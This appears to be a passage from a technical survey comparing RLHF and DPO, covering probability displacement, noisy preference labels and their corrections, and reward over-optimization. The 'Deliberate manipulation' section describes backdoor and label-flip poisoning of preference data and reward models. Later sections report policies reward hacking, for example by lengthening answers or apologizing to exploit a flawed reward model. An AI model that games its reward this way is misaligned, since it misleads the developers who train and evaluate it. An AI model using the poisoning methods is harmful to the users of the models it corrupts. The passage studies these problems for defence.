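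In the refusal experiment, filtering out similar pairs increased refusals more than adding the supervised term did. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell when they kept more, so the best results required discarding at least 85% of the data. Such filtering can also remove useful examples. Xu and colleagues' model became much less helpful when trained without the pairs in which both answers were safe.

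Anchored losses keep all the data but treat an answer differently when its probability falls. *Smaug*'s version, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the preferred answer's probability drops below its reference value. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the KL penalty behind DPO. They prove that the same DPO loss follows from a flawed objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If $t$ is an answer's probability divided by its reference probability, each answer contributes $t\log t$ to the penalty. This term is lowest at $t=1/e$ rather than $t=1$, so the penalty favors cutting the probability of an answer in the dataset to about 37% of its reference value.

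Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. In effect, it divides β by $t$, so the pull towards the reference model strengthens as an answer becomes rarer. To reach a loss of 0.036 at β = 0.1 with the preferred answer unchanged, DPO has to lower the rejected answer's log-probability by 33, and SquaredPO by about 2.6. When Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries, they found less displacement than with DPO, but they describe the method's results on standard benchmarks only as competitive with DPO's. Preventing displacement seems to bring little benefit when the displacement was mostly harmless.

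Fresh samples should reduce the squeezing effect, because a policy seldom generates answers that are very unlikely under it. Ren and Sutherland got some of this benefit without fresh samples. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, which made the rejected ones more likely. At that stage, the model was slightly worse than the usual one, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

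But two answers from the same model are likely to resemble each other, which makes the overlap problem worse. In the refusal experiment, the starting model wrote both answers in each pair, and refusals still fell sharply.

### The same effect in reinforcement learning

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO also lower the probability of answers that score below average. Deng, Ren and colleagues tested whether this makes correct answers less likely too in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025). For each mathematics question, they had a model write eight answers, applied a single GRPO update, measured the change in the correct answers' log-probability, and reset the model. On some questions the correct answers barely became more likely, and on others they became less likely, especially with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

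The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong answers were almost right, or were right but in the wrong format. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it penalizes the correct steps along with the mistake. The penalty is heaviest when wrong answers are rare. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

Removing the negative updates made the likelihood of correct answers rise much more, but lowered average test performance by 1.3%, so these updates evidently teach the model something useful. Reducing them only on the tokens that most harm the likelihood of correct answers improved results on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

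The effect can be far more destructive in longer tasks. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions by querying a search engine. Between steps 60 and 120 of a GRPO run, the reward kept rising while correct answers slowly became less likely. Their probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. Late in the run, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer, so GRPO was penalizing good searches. A penalty on the tokens responsible for the decline stabilized training and raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model by 45% over ordinary GRPO.

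The paper notes that PPO is comparatively stable in this setting. This may be because PPO's value model can assign different advantages to a good search and to the bad answer that follows it.

Squeezing occurs in reinforcement learning too. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that when GRPO penalizes a token, the most likely alternative's score rises the most, and *SPS* (2026) links this to the model's answers becoming less varied. The search agents failed in the opposite way, as probability spread over more and more tokens until the text became nonsense.

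Displacement can therefore occur in reinforcement learning too, but reinforcement learning scores answers that the policy generates during training, a safeguard that offline DPO lacks. In the refusal experiment, a policy trained with reinforcement learning would soon have produced compliant answers and been penalized for them. Both of Deng and colleagues' studies used GRPO on questions with checkable answers, so it remains unclear how reliable this safeguard is when the reward comes from a model of human preferences.

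## How wrong or manipulated labels affect each method

Some preference labels are wrong. A labeler may misread an answer or click the wrong button, and someone with access to the data may mislabel pairs on purpose. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the usual share of noisy pairs at 20% to 40%, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% for most annotation.

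Labels alone cannot show whether labelers disagree because they make mistakes or because they hold different views. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That rate could come from labelers who all held the same view and each made mistakes 16% of the time, or from labelers who made no mistakes but held different views.

### What random flips do to the optimum

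Suppose 90% of people prefer one answer to another, and 20% of the labels flip at random. The share of labels favoring that answer is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A model fitted to these labels learns a reward gap of log(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05 instead of the true gap of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's log-probability margin therefore differs from the reference model's by about 10.5 instead of 22.

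The better answer keeps the higher reward as long as fewer than half the labels flip, but the reward gap shrinks more for strong preferences than for weak ones. If 20% of labels flip, the gap for a 60% preference falls from 0.41 to 0.24, while the gap for a 99% preference falls from 4.60 to 1.35. No gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 at that flip rate. Lowering β cannot undo the shrinkage because it is uneven.

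Wang and colleagues prove that this distortion is the same for a reward model and DPO's implicit reward. With unlimited data, flexible models and perfect optimization, randomly flipped labels therefore hurt RLHF and DPO equally. If one method is more robust to them, the cause must be finite data, the limits of the models or the training process.

Flipped labels can also make the Bradley-Terry model misspecified when it would have fit the clean labels. If three answers have true rewards spaced 2.20 apart and 20% of the labels are flipped, the labels imply a gap of 1.05 between neighbors but only 1.34 between the best and worst answers, where Bradley-Terry requires 2.09. No reward function fits all three comparisons, so both methods have to compromise.

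### Near-certain labels and IPO's fixed target

Many datasets contain only one label per pair. As far as the loss is concerned, people then prefer the labeled answer 100% of the time, even if the true figure is 51% or the label is a mistake. If Δ is the gap in implicit reward, the slope of DPO's loss on such a pair is

$$\sigma(\Delta)-1,$$

which approaches zero as the gap grows but never reaches it. The loss is lowest at an infinite gap, where the policy never gives the rejected answer. A larger β slows the movement of the log-probability margin but leaves the optimum at infinity, so the pull towards the reference model no longer limits where training ends up.

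Wrong labels also get the most weight in the gradient. If the policy has correctly learned a gap of 3, a correctly labeled pair has a weight of about 0.05 and a mislabeled one about 0.95. Near the end of training, one wrong label can therefore affect the gradient as much as 20 correct ones.

IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error:

$$\Big((m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

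where $m_\theta$ and $m_{\text{ref}}$ are the log-probability margins of the policy and the reference model. At β = 0.1, the policy's margin should end up 5 above the reference model's. Any further movement raises the loss.

If a share $p$ of the labels favors an answer, IPO's best change in the margin is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. In the example, this is 4 without flips and 2.4 with them. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels multiplies every such change by 0.6, which has the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to about 0.17. A developer who knew the flip rate could cancel the distortion by lowering β, but could not do so with DPO.

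IPO's fixed target limits how far a wrong label can move the policy, but the movement is still in the wrong direction. Because IPO squares the error, the label's effect also grows the more strongly the policy favors the other response, whereas the weight in DPO levels off at 1. The fixed target does not protect other abilities either. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data with either DPO or IPO got markedly worse at common-sense reasoning and mathematics.

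### The same labels in a reward model

One-sided labels also push the gaps between a reward model's scores towards infinity, but those scores are fixed once the developer stops training it. If it scores two answers 3 apart, RLHF's optimum at β = 0.1 moves the margin by 30, and longer reinforcement learning doesn't change that target. DPO trains the policy directly on the labels, so every further pass through the data can push the policy further.

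A reward model may also be less affected by individual labeling errors, because correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh a wrong one. But once it has learned an error, it repeats the error on every new answer it scores. Both effects are consistent with the experiment by Zhang, Zhou and Cai, in which a separate reward model improved results when 30% of the labels were flipped and worsened them at 45%.

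That study compared two forms of DPO. Few studies directly compare PPO and DPO in ways that bear on noise, and *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) offers only indirect evidence. It trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method under three random seeds and measured how similar the resulting parameter changes were across seeds, with 1 meaning the same direction. DPO's runs scored at least 0.998. PPO's scored between 0.87 and 0.93 for single training directions, and between 0.21 and 0.26 for vectors that combined a positive and a negative direction.

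The paper suggests that PPO is sensitive to noise in the reward, but this test is better evidence about training stability than about wrong labels. Nobody flipped any labels, and PPO samples new answers in every run, so its runs would differ even with a perfect reward.

### How many flips direct methods tolerate

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, measured how flipped labels affect three direct methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss stops widening the implicit reward gap once it reaches 1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on statements that a model with a certain trait would or would not make, and raised the flip rate from 0% to 50% in five-point steps. Accuracy was the share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, averaged over ten runs.

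How quickly accuracy fell depended on the data. For one trait, the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart, and accuracy held up until many labels were flipped. For another, they were closer together, and accuracy began to fall much sooner, in a nearly straight line. All three losses followed this pattern, so IPO's fixed target gave no obvious protection. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements more clearly and tolerated more flipped labels, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worst.

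Im and Li's theory explains why more data can compensate for flipped labels. When the two kinds of example are poorly separated, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where ε is the flip rate. That is about 2.8 times as many pairs at 20% flips as with no flips, and 25 times as many at 40%. But ranking short statements is much easier than writing good answers, so the tolerance they found may not carry over to a chat model.

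### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate ε can build it into the loss. The simplest correction, cDPO, treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$. At ε = 0.2, training stops widening a pair's gap once it reaches 1.39. This keeps the gap from growing without limit, but it further shrinks a gap that flipped labels have already reduced. In the example above, cDPO lowers the fitted gap from 1.05 to 0.59.

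*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a correction, rDPO, that removes the distortion. If $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is DPO's loss on a pair as labeled and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ the loss with the label reversed, rDPO minimizes

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals DPO's loss on the clean labels, so the fitted gap returns to 2.20. However, the correction increases the error from limited data by a factor of order $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.7 at 20% flips and 5 at 40%. At 50%, the labels contain no information. The same correction works for training a reward model.

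However, rDPO makes the problem of one-sided labels worse. It adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.33 when 20% of labels are flipped, to every pair's gradient weight. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the implicit reward gap between the two responses grows, but rDPO's never drops below that added amount.

Wang and colleagues start instead from the probability of the label that the data actually contain. If the model gives the labeled preference a probability of $p$, their loss is, apart from a constant,

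$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)\big].$$

This loss gives little weight to labels that are improbable under the model. At ε = 0.2, a label with a probability of 5% has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.95 in DPO. Wang and colleagues derive the loss for both reward models and DPO.

They also prove that assuming too high a flip rate does no harm, which would help because nobody knows the true rate. But the proof assumes that everyone would prefer the same answer if nobody made mistakes. Suppose 70% of people prefer an answer and no labels flip. If a developer assumes a 20% flip rate, the correction would treat some of the minority's honest labels as errors and estimate that 83% prefer the answer. The reward gap would nearly double, from 0.85 to 1.61.

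### Estimating which labels are wrong

Two other methods use the same kind of loss but estimate ε during training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is. If an annotator is right with probability η, and the model gives the labeled preference a probability of $p$, the chance that the label is correct is

$$w=\frac{\eta\,p}{\eta\,p+(1-\eta)(1-p)}.$$

With η = 0.9, $w$ is 0.9 when the model assigns the original and reversed labels equal probability ($p=0.5$). If the model assigns the original label a low probability ($p=0.05$), $w$ drops to 0.32, and the pair counts more towards the reversed label than the original. The annotator's reliability then becomes the average $w$ of their labels, and the cycle repeats.

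Cao and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities match people's true preferences. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could override correct labels. An annotator with sincere but unusual views would also look unreliable.

Their main experiments added no flipped labels, so they test whether the method helps with the noise already in ordinary data. On AlpacaEval, the method raised DPO's score from 28.5% to 35.5% on Mistral 7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% on Llama 3 8B. On data from 227 human annotators, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points. The largest gain depended on tuning. Mistral reached 35.5% when η started at 0.9, but only about 31% when it started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. In the same comparison, rDPO scored slightly below ordinary DPO on both models, and its constant push on one-sided labels may help explain why.

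In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts this rate from the answers' lengths, probabilities under the policy and implicit rewards. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each cell gives accuracy on clean test pairs, then the win rate against the supervised model. In HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data, the preferred and rejected answers differ much more clearly than in UltraFeedback.

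| Method | UltraFeedback, no flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | HH Golden, no flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 / 67.0 | 58.6 / 56.4 | 51.9 / 64.4 | 98.9 / 87.0 | 83.5 / 30.0 | 58.6 / 26.9 |
| cDPO | 67.2 / 66.7 | 59.0 / 66.1 | 53.9 / 67.1 | 99.2 / 88.4 | 82.5 / 62.3 | 60.9 / 49.1 |
| rDPO | 70.1 / 65.6 | 61.7 / 54.9 | 47.7 / 57.8 | 96.8 / 77.3 | 87.8 / 53.6 | 56.8 / 54.1 |
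| FA-DPO | 73.1 / 66.9 | 69.8 / 66.9 | 70.8 / 69.8 | 99.6 / 88.7 | 98.1 / 82.9 | 98.8 / 78.6 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the generated text. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels reduced DPO's accuracy almost to chance but lowered its win rate by less than three points. On HH Golden, flipping 10% left DPO's accuracy at 93.5%, while its win rate fell from 87.0% to 34.1%. Reporting only accuracy can therefore badly overstate or understate the damage.

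Flipped labels barely affected FA-DPO, in large part because of how the team chose the flips. The team used a model based on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses to detect flips, rather than flipping labels at random, and the resulting flip probabilities closely followed the answers' average length. The experiment shows that a developer can undo predictable errors, but not that human errors are so predictable. On Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO's win rate was 68.5% and DPO's was 56.1%, a wider gap than with the Pythia model on the same dataset.

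Other methods filter out uncertain pairs or look for suspicious ones by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers, according to an overview in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026). *PLC-DPO* (2026) objects that most corrections treat a label as either right or flipped, although some pairs are so close that the model learns nothing from either label.

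### Preparing for the worst case

A developer can also avoid estimating the flip rate and guard against the worst plausible error. DPO-PRO, which Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from an estimate $q$ of the share of people who prefer an answer. It then moves $q$ in whichever direction raises the policy's loss, by up to

$$\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

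where ρ sets the degree of caution. With $q=0.7$ and ρ = 0.1, a policy that already favors the answer trains as if only about 55% of people preferred it. This discourages confidence where people are divided. But the adjustment is zero when $q$ is 0 or 1, so on a dataset with one yes-or-no label per pair, DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. It needs several votes on each pair, or a model that supplies probabilities.

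The team tested it on UltraFeedback with a small Phi-3 model. They treated a reward model's probabilities as the true preferences and mixed in reversed ones. Dr.DPO, an earlier worst-case method, guards against errors in the whole dataset rather than only in the preferences. Each cell gives the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, first with a reward model as the judge and then with GPT-4o mini.

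| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| Dr.DPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO and Dr.DPO both scored higher than DPO-PRO with either judge. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level when the reward model was the judge. DPO-PRO led with both judges only at 60%, where most labels are wrong and a method can score higher simply by learning less from them.

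In a second task, a Llama 3 8B model wrote rules for allocating calls in a maternal health program. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and DPO won 45.0%. With no labels flipped, DPO-PRO won only 35.3%. Wrong labels should not improve a model by almost 29 points, so these scores probably vary widely between runs.

These four experiments, from Im and Li's to DPO-PRO's, show that wrong labels can seriously harm DPO and that corrections sometimes help. None of them included a model trained with PPO, so they can't show that wrong labels would have harmed RLHF less, particularly since several of the corrections apply equally well to a reward model.

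### Deliberate manipulation

Randomly flipped labels partly cancel out over a large dataset. An attacker can make all the errors push the model in the same direction, so corrupting a much smaller share of the data may do as much damage.

The best-known comparison favors RLHF. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors, which make a model behave harmfully only when a particular cue appears. They changed the behavior of DPO models by corrupting as little as 0.5% of the data, and put the share needed for PPO-based methods at 4% or more. Their experiments were on DPO, with Llama, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters, so the two percentages do not come from a controlled test on the same data and models. They also apply only to backdoors.

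Theory doesn't support a fixed ranking either. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) compares how many corrupted pairs an attacker would need to steer each method towards a chosen policy, assuming policies of a simple mathematical form. DPO becomes less vulnerable relative to RLHF as the attacker's chosen policy gets further from the reference model, because DPO tends more strongly to stay near the reference.

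A separate reward model does not guarantee protection against manipulated labels. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), corrupted preferences misled a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and the language model trained on its scores picked up the attacker's intended bias. A reward model about a quarter of that size was not an effective defense, which is evidence against the idea that a less flexible reward model will average out bad data. The paper predicts that PPO would be vulnerable too but did not test it.

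Most of the corrections described above assume that errors are random or follow a pattern the developer can model, but an attacker can choose errors that do neither. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) identifies protection against deliberate flips as a gap in research on offline training, and proposes versions of DPO designed to resist an attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels.

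## Training past the point where quality peaks

RLHF and DPO both train a model to score well on a stand-in for human judgment, which is a learned reward in RLHF and an implicit one in DPO. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is *over-optimization*, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

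Tracking over-optimization with human judges is expensive because people would have to rate answers from many stages of many runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those pairs and used PPO to train a policy against each proxy. They could then score the policy's answers with the gold model at every stage.

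The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The same thing happened without reinforcement learning, when the team sampled $n$ answers from the policy and kept the one the proxy scored highest. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 samples, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The gold score for this riddle recovered with much larger samples. Results for single prompts are erratic, but the averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve.

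### The curve and its peak

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For PPO, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from the starting policy's score, closely follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each reward model. The slope of this curve is $a-b\log d-b$. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

$$d_{\text{peak}}=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R(d_{\text{peak}})=b\,d_{\text{peak}}.$$

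The score returns to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times the distance of the peak. The entire gain is therefore lost when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$. With $a=1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the best score from 1.36 to 1.79. A better reward model therefore lets the policy improve for longer and reach a higher peak.

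More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but using four times as many new comparisons raised it substantially.

Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked in quality at almost the same KL divergence.

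Gao and colleagues also used the curve to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during a run. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ and the constants stay the same, the final score is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k.$$

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in later experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where retraining slowed over-optimization but each further round helped less.

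The gold model is only a model of people's choices. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but it does not measure any gap between those labels and what people want.

### The same pattern in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimizes too. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

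With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a weak pull towards the reference model (a small β) did best after about a quarter of the data, roughly 23,000 pairs, and then got worse. DPO training commonly runs for one full pass through the data, so a developer who uses a small β may train well past the peak.

The curve that Gao and colleagues found for PPO also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a hump without showing that the logarithmic formula is the right one. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so its standard error is about three points. The hump is more convincing than any single point on it because it appeared with every loss, and again when the team trained a Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data.

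The 1-billion-parameter models began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter models held up better, and with IPO they showed little or no decline. Under PPO, policy size hardly changed the position of the peak, but small reward models led to earlier peaks. The DPO results are consistent with this because in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a small policy means a small reward model.

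### Different causes

In RLHF, the reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers in the reward model's training data, and the policy shifts towards answers that the reward model overrates.

Many different policies can have the same DPO loss, as in the earlier examples with three answers and one comparison. The same problem arises when two people label a pair of answers and disagree. The loss is then lowest whenever training has changed both answers' probabilities by the same factor, even if most of the probability has moved to a third answer.

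Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a small network that chose paths through a tree and was trained on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto paths that weren't in the data. Repeated DPO runs distributed that probability differently, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine where it goes.

A small β makes matters worse because one overrated continuation can then determine how good a partial answer looks. The value of a partial answer is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, where r is the reward and the expectation is over the reference model's continuations. Suppose 99% of continuations have a reward of 1, and the model wrongly assigns a reward of 2 to the other 1%. The value is 1.02 at β = 1, 1.54 at β = 0.1 and 1.95 at β = 0.01. RLHF's optimal policy depends on the same formula, so an error in a separate reward model would have the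 same effect.

### Longer answers and other shortcuts

Answer length is the best-known feature that both methods exploit. If the longer answer in a pair is usually the better one, a reward model can learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues observed policies writing very long answers when short ones would have been better, but didn't measure the effect. Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers lengthen in online DPO for the same reason.

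A policy can exploit other features in the same way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologized more and more until training collapsed.

Offline DPO can also exaggerate a preference for length in its data. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO models' answers kept getting longer after the models' true win rate had stopped improving. In their own experiments, an answer's length predicted its implicit reward best in the smallest models and in runs held close to the reference model. They suggest that models rely on the simplest features when they have little capacity or must stay close to the reference model. Part of the link between length and reward is arithmetic, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens and each token the policy samples adds a positive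 amount on average.

Penalizing length did not prevent over-optimization. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with a length penalty had a higher win rate after correction for length, but its quality still peaked and then fell. At low KL divergence, it did worse than the model trained without the penalty.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with KL penalties of several strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping it early would. It could hold a run near the peak but did not raise it. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

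They also found that PPO moves much further from the initial model, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-$n$ sampling does for the same improvement. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different optimizers. Studies that compare PPO and DPO at equal KL divergence may therefore be misleading. Comparing the best quality each method reaches avoids this problem.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$, an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average learned reward by at least 10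 at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. With errors above a million, it needs such answers only once in 100,000 for the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003. The learned reward rises, but the answers are almost always as good or bad as before.

If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 however large the errors were. The practical risk therefore depends on which kind of error real reward models make. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for so much divergence. More powerful searches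 might still find worse errors.

This makes the extreme failure unlikely in the models Kwa and colleagues tested, but it doesn't explain ordinary over-optimization. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit. The policies Gao and colleagues trained got worse anyway. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors and quality are not independent, because the features that a reward model overrates can themselves make answers worse. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would rule out the heavy-tailed failure but would not remove this dependence.

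### Chi-squared regularization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's answers. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio instead. The chi-squared divergence also limits how much a reward's average error can grow from the reference model's answers to the policy's.

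In DPO, this takes a one-line change. If $z$ is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, the implicit reward becomes

$$\beta\,(z+\log z)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\beta\log z.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times as likely as the reference model does. The added penalty lowers this limit to roughly 11 times.

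In one of the paper's examples, the reference model gives a decent answer (true reward 0.5) 50% of the time, a useless one (0) 40% of the time, and a brilliant one (1) and a terrible one (0) 5% of the time each. If the data contain neither of the rare answers, the learned reward may swap their values. If it does, a policy trained with the usual KL penalty at β = 0.1 gives the terrible answer 94% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.03, down from the reference model's 0.30. With the chi-squared penalty, the policy gives the terrible answer 26% of the time and the decent one 72%, for an average of 0.36. Even with the best choice of β, the KL-penalized policy would average only about 0.34.

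Huang and colleagues tested their version, χPO, on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives average win rates over three runs, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

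At the usual settings, β = 0.05 and one pass, the methods tied within the margin of error, but χPO tolerates long training and a badly chosen β much better. The comparison somewhat overstates this advantage, because the same β keeps a χPO policy closer to the reference model. χPO still lost more than eight points by the fourth pass at β = 0.05, so it reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it.

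Huang and colleagues also prove a similar guarantee for RLHF with a chi-squared penalty, but they tested only the DPO-based version. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends that version to training with privacy protection and to robust training.

### Ensembles

In RLHF, a developer can guard against errors in any one reward model by training an ensemble of them and using the lowest score. Suppose three models score one answer 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and another 4.0, 0.5 and 3.8. The second answer has the higher average, but its lowest score is 0.5, so the policy learns to prefer the first. This doesn't help when all the models share an error, such as scoring long answers too highly. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that reward-model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

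*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, an ensemble method for DPO. PEPO splits the preference data into parts and trains a small add-on to the model on each part with a version of DPO. When generating an answer, it favors tokens that are likely under all the resulting policies.

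The experiments used UltraFeedback to train models with 7 billion parameters or more, with either DPO or PEPO, an ensemble method. On every starting model, DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. PEPO's rose and leveled off once the ensemble had two or three members. On the 7-billion-parameter models, adding more members made the results worse because each member had less training data.

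The team also compared PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus a supervised term, each at its best point in training. Against the starting model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons on a Llama model, χPO 70.7% and the supervised variant 69.7%. On Mistral 7B, the win rates were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. These conditions were unfavorable to χPO because its guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the answers in the data, whereas those in UltraFeedback came from other models, including GPT-4.

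PEPO has to run every member of the ensemble to generate an answer, and it doesn't produce a single model that a developer could train further. Its guarantee covers only an idealized setting with a finite list of prompts and answers and no neural network. Barla and colleagues did not compare it with PPO, with or without a reward-model ensemble.

### When to stop

The easiest defense is to stop at the peak, but DPO's default training metrics don't show where the peak is. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss predicted quality no better. Barla and colleagues stopped DPO where the loss on held-out pairs was lowest and got a worse model than the best one in the run.

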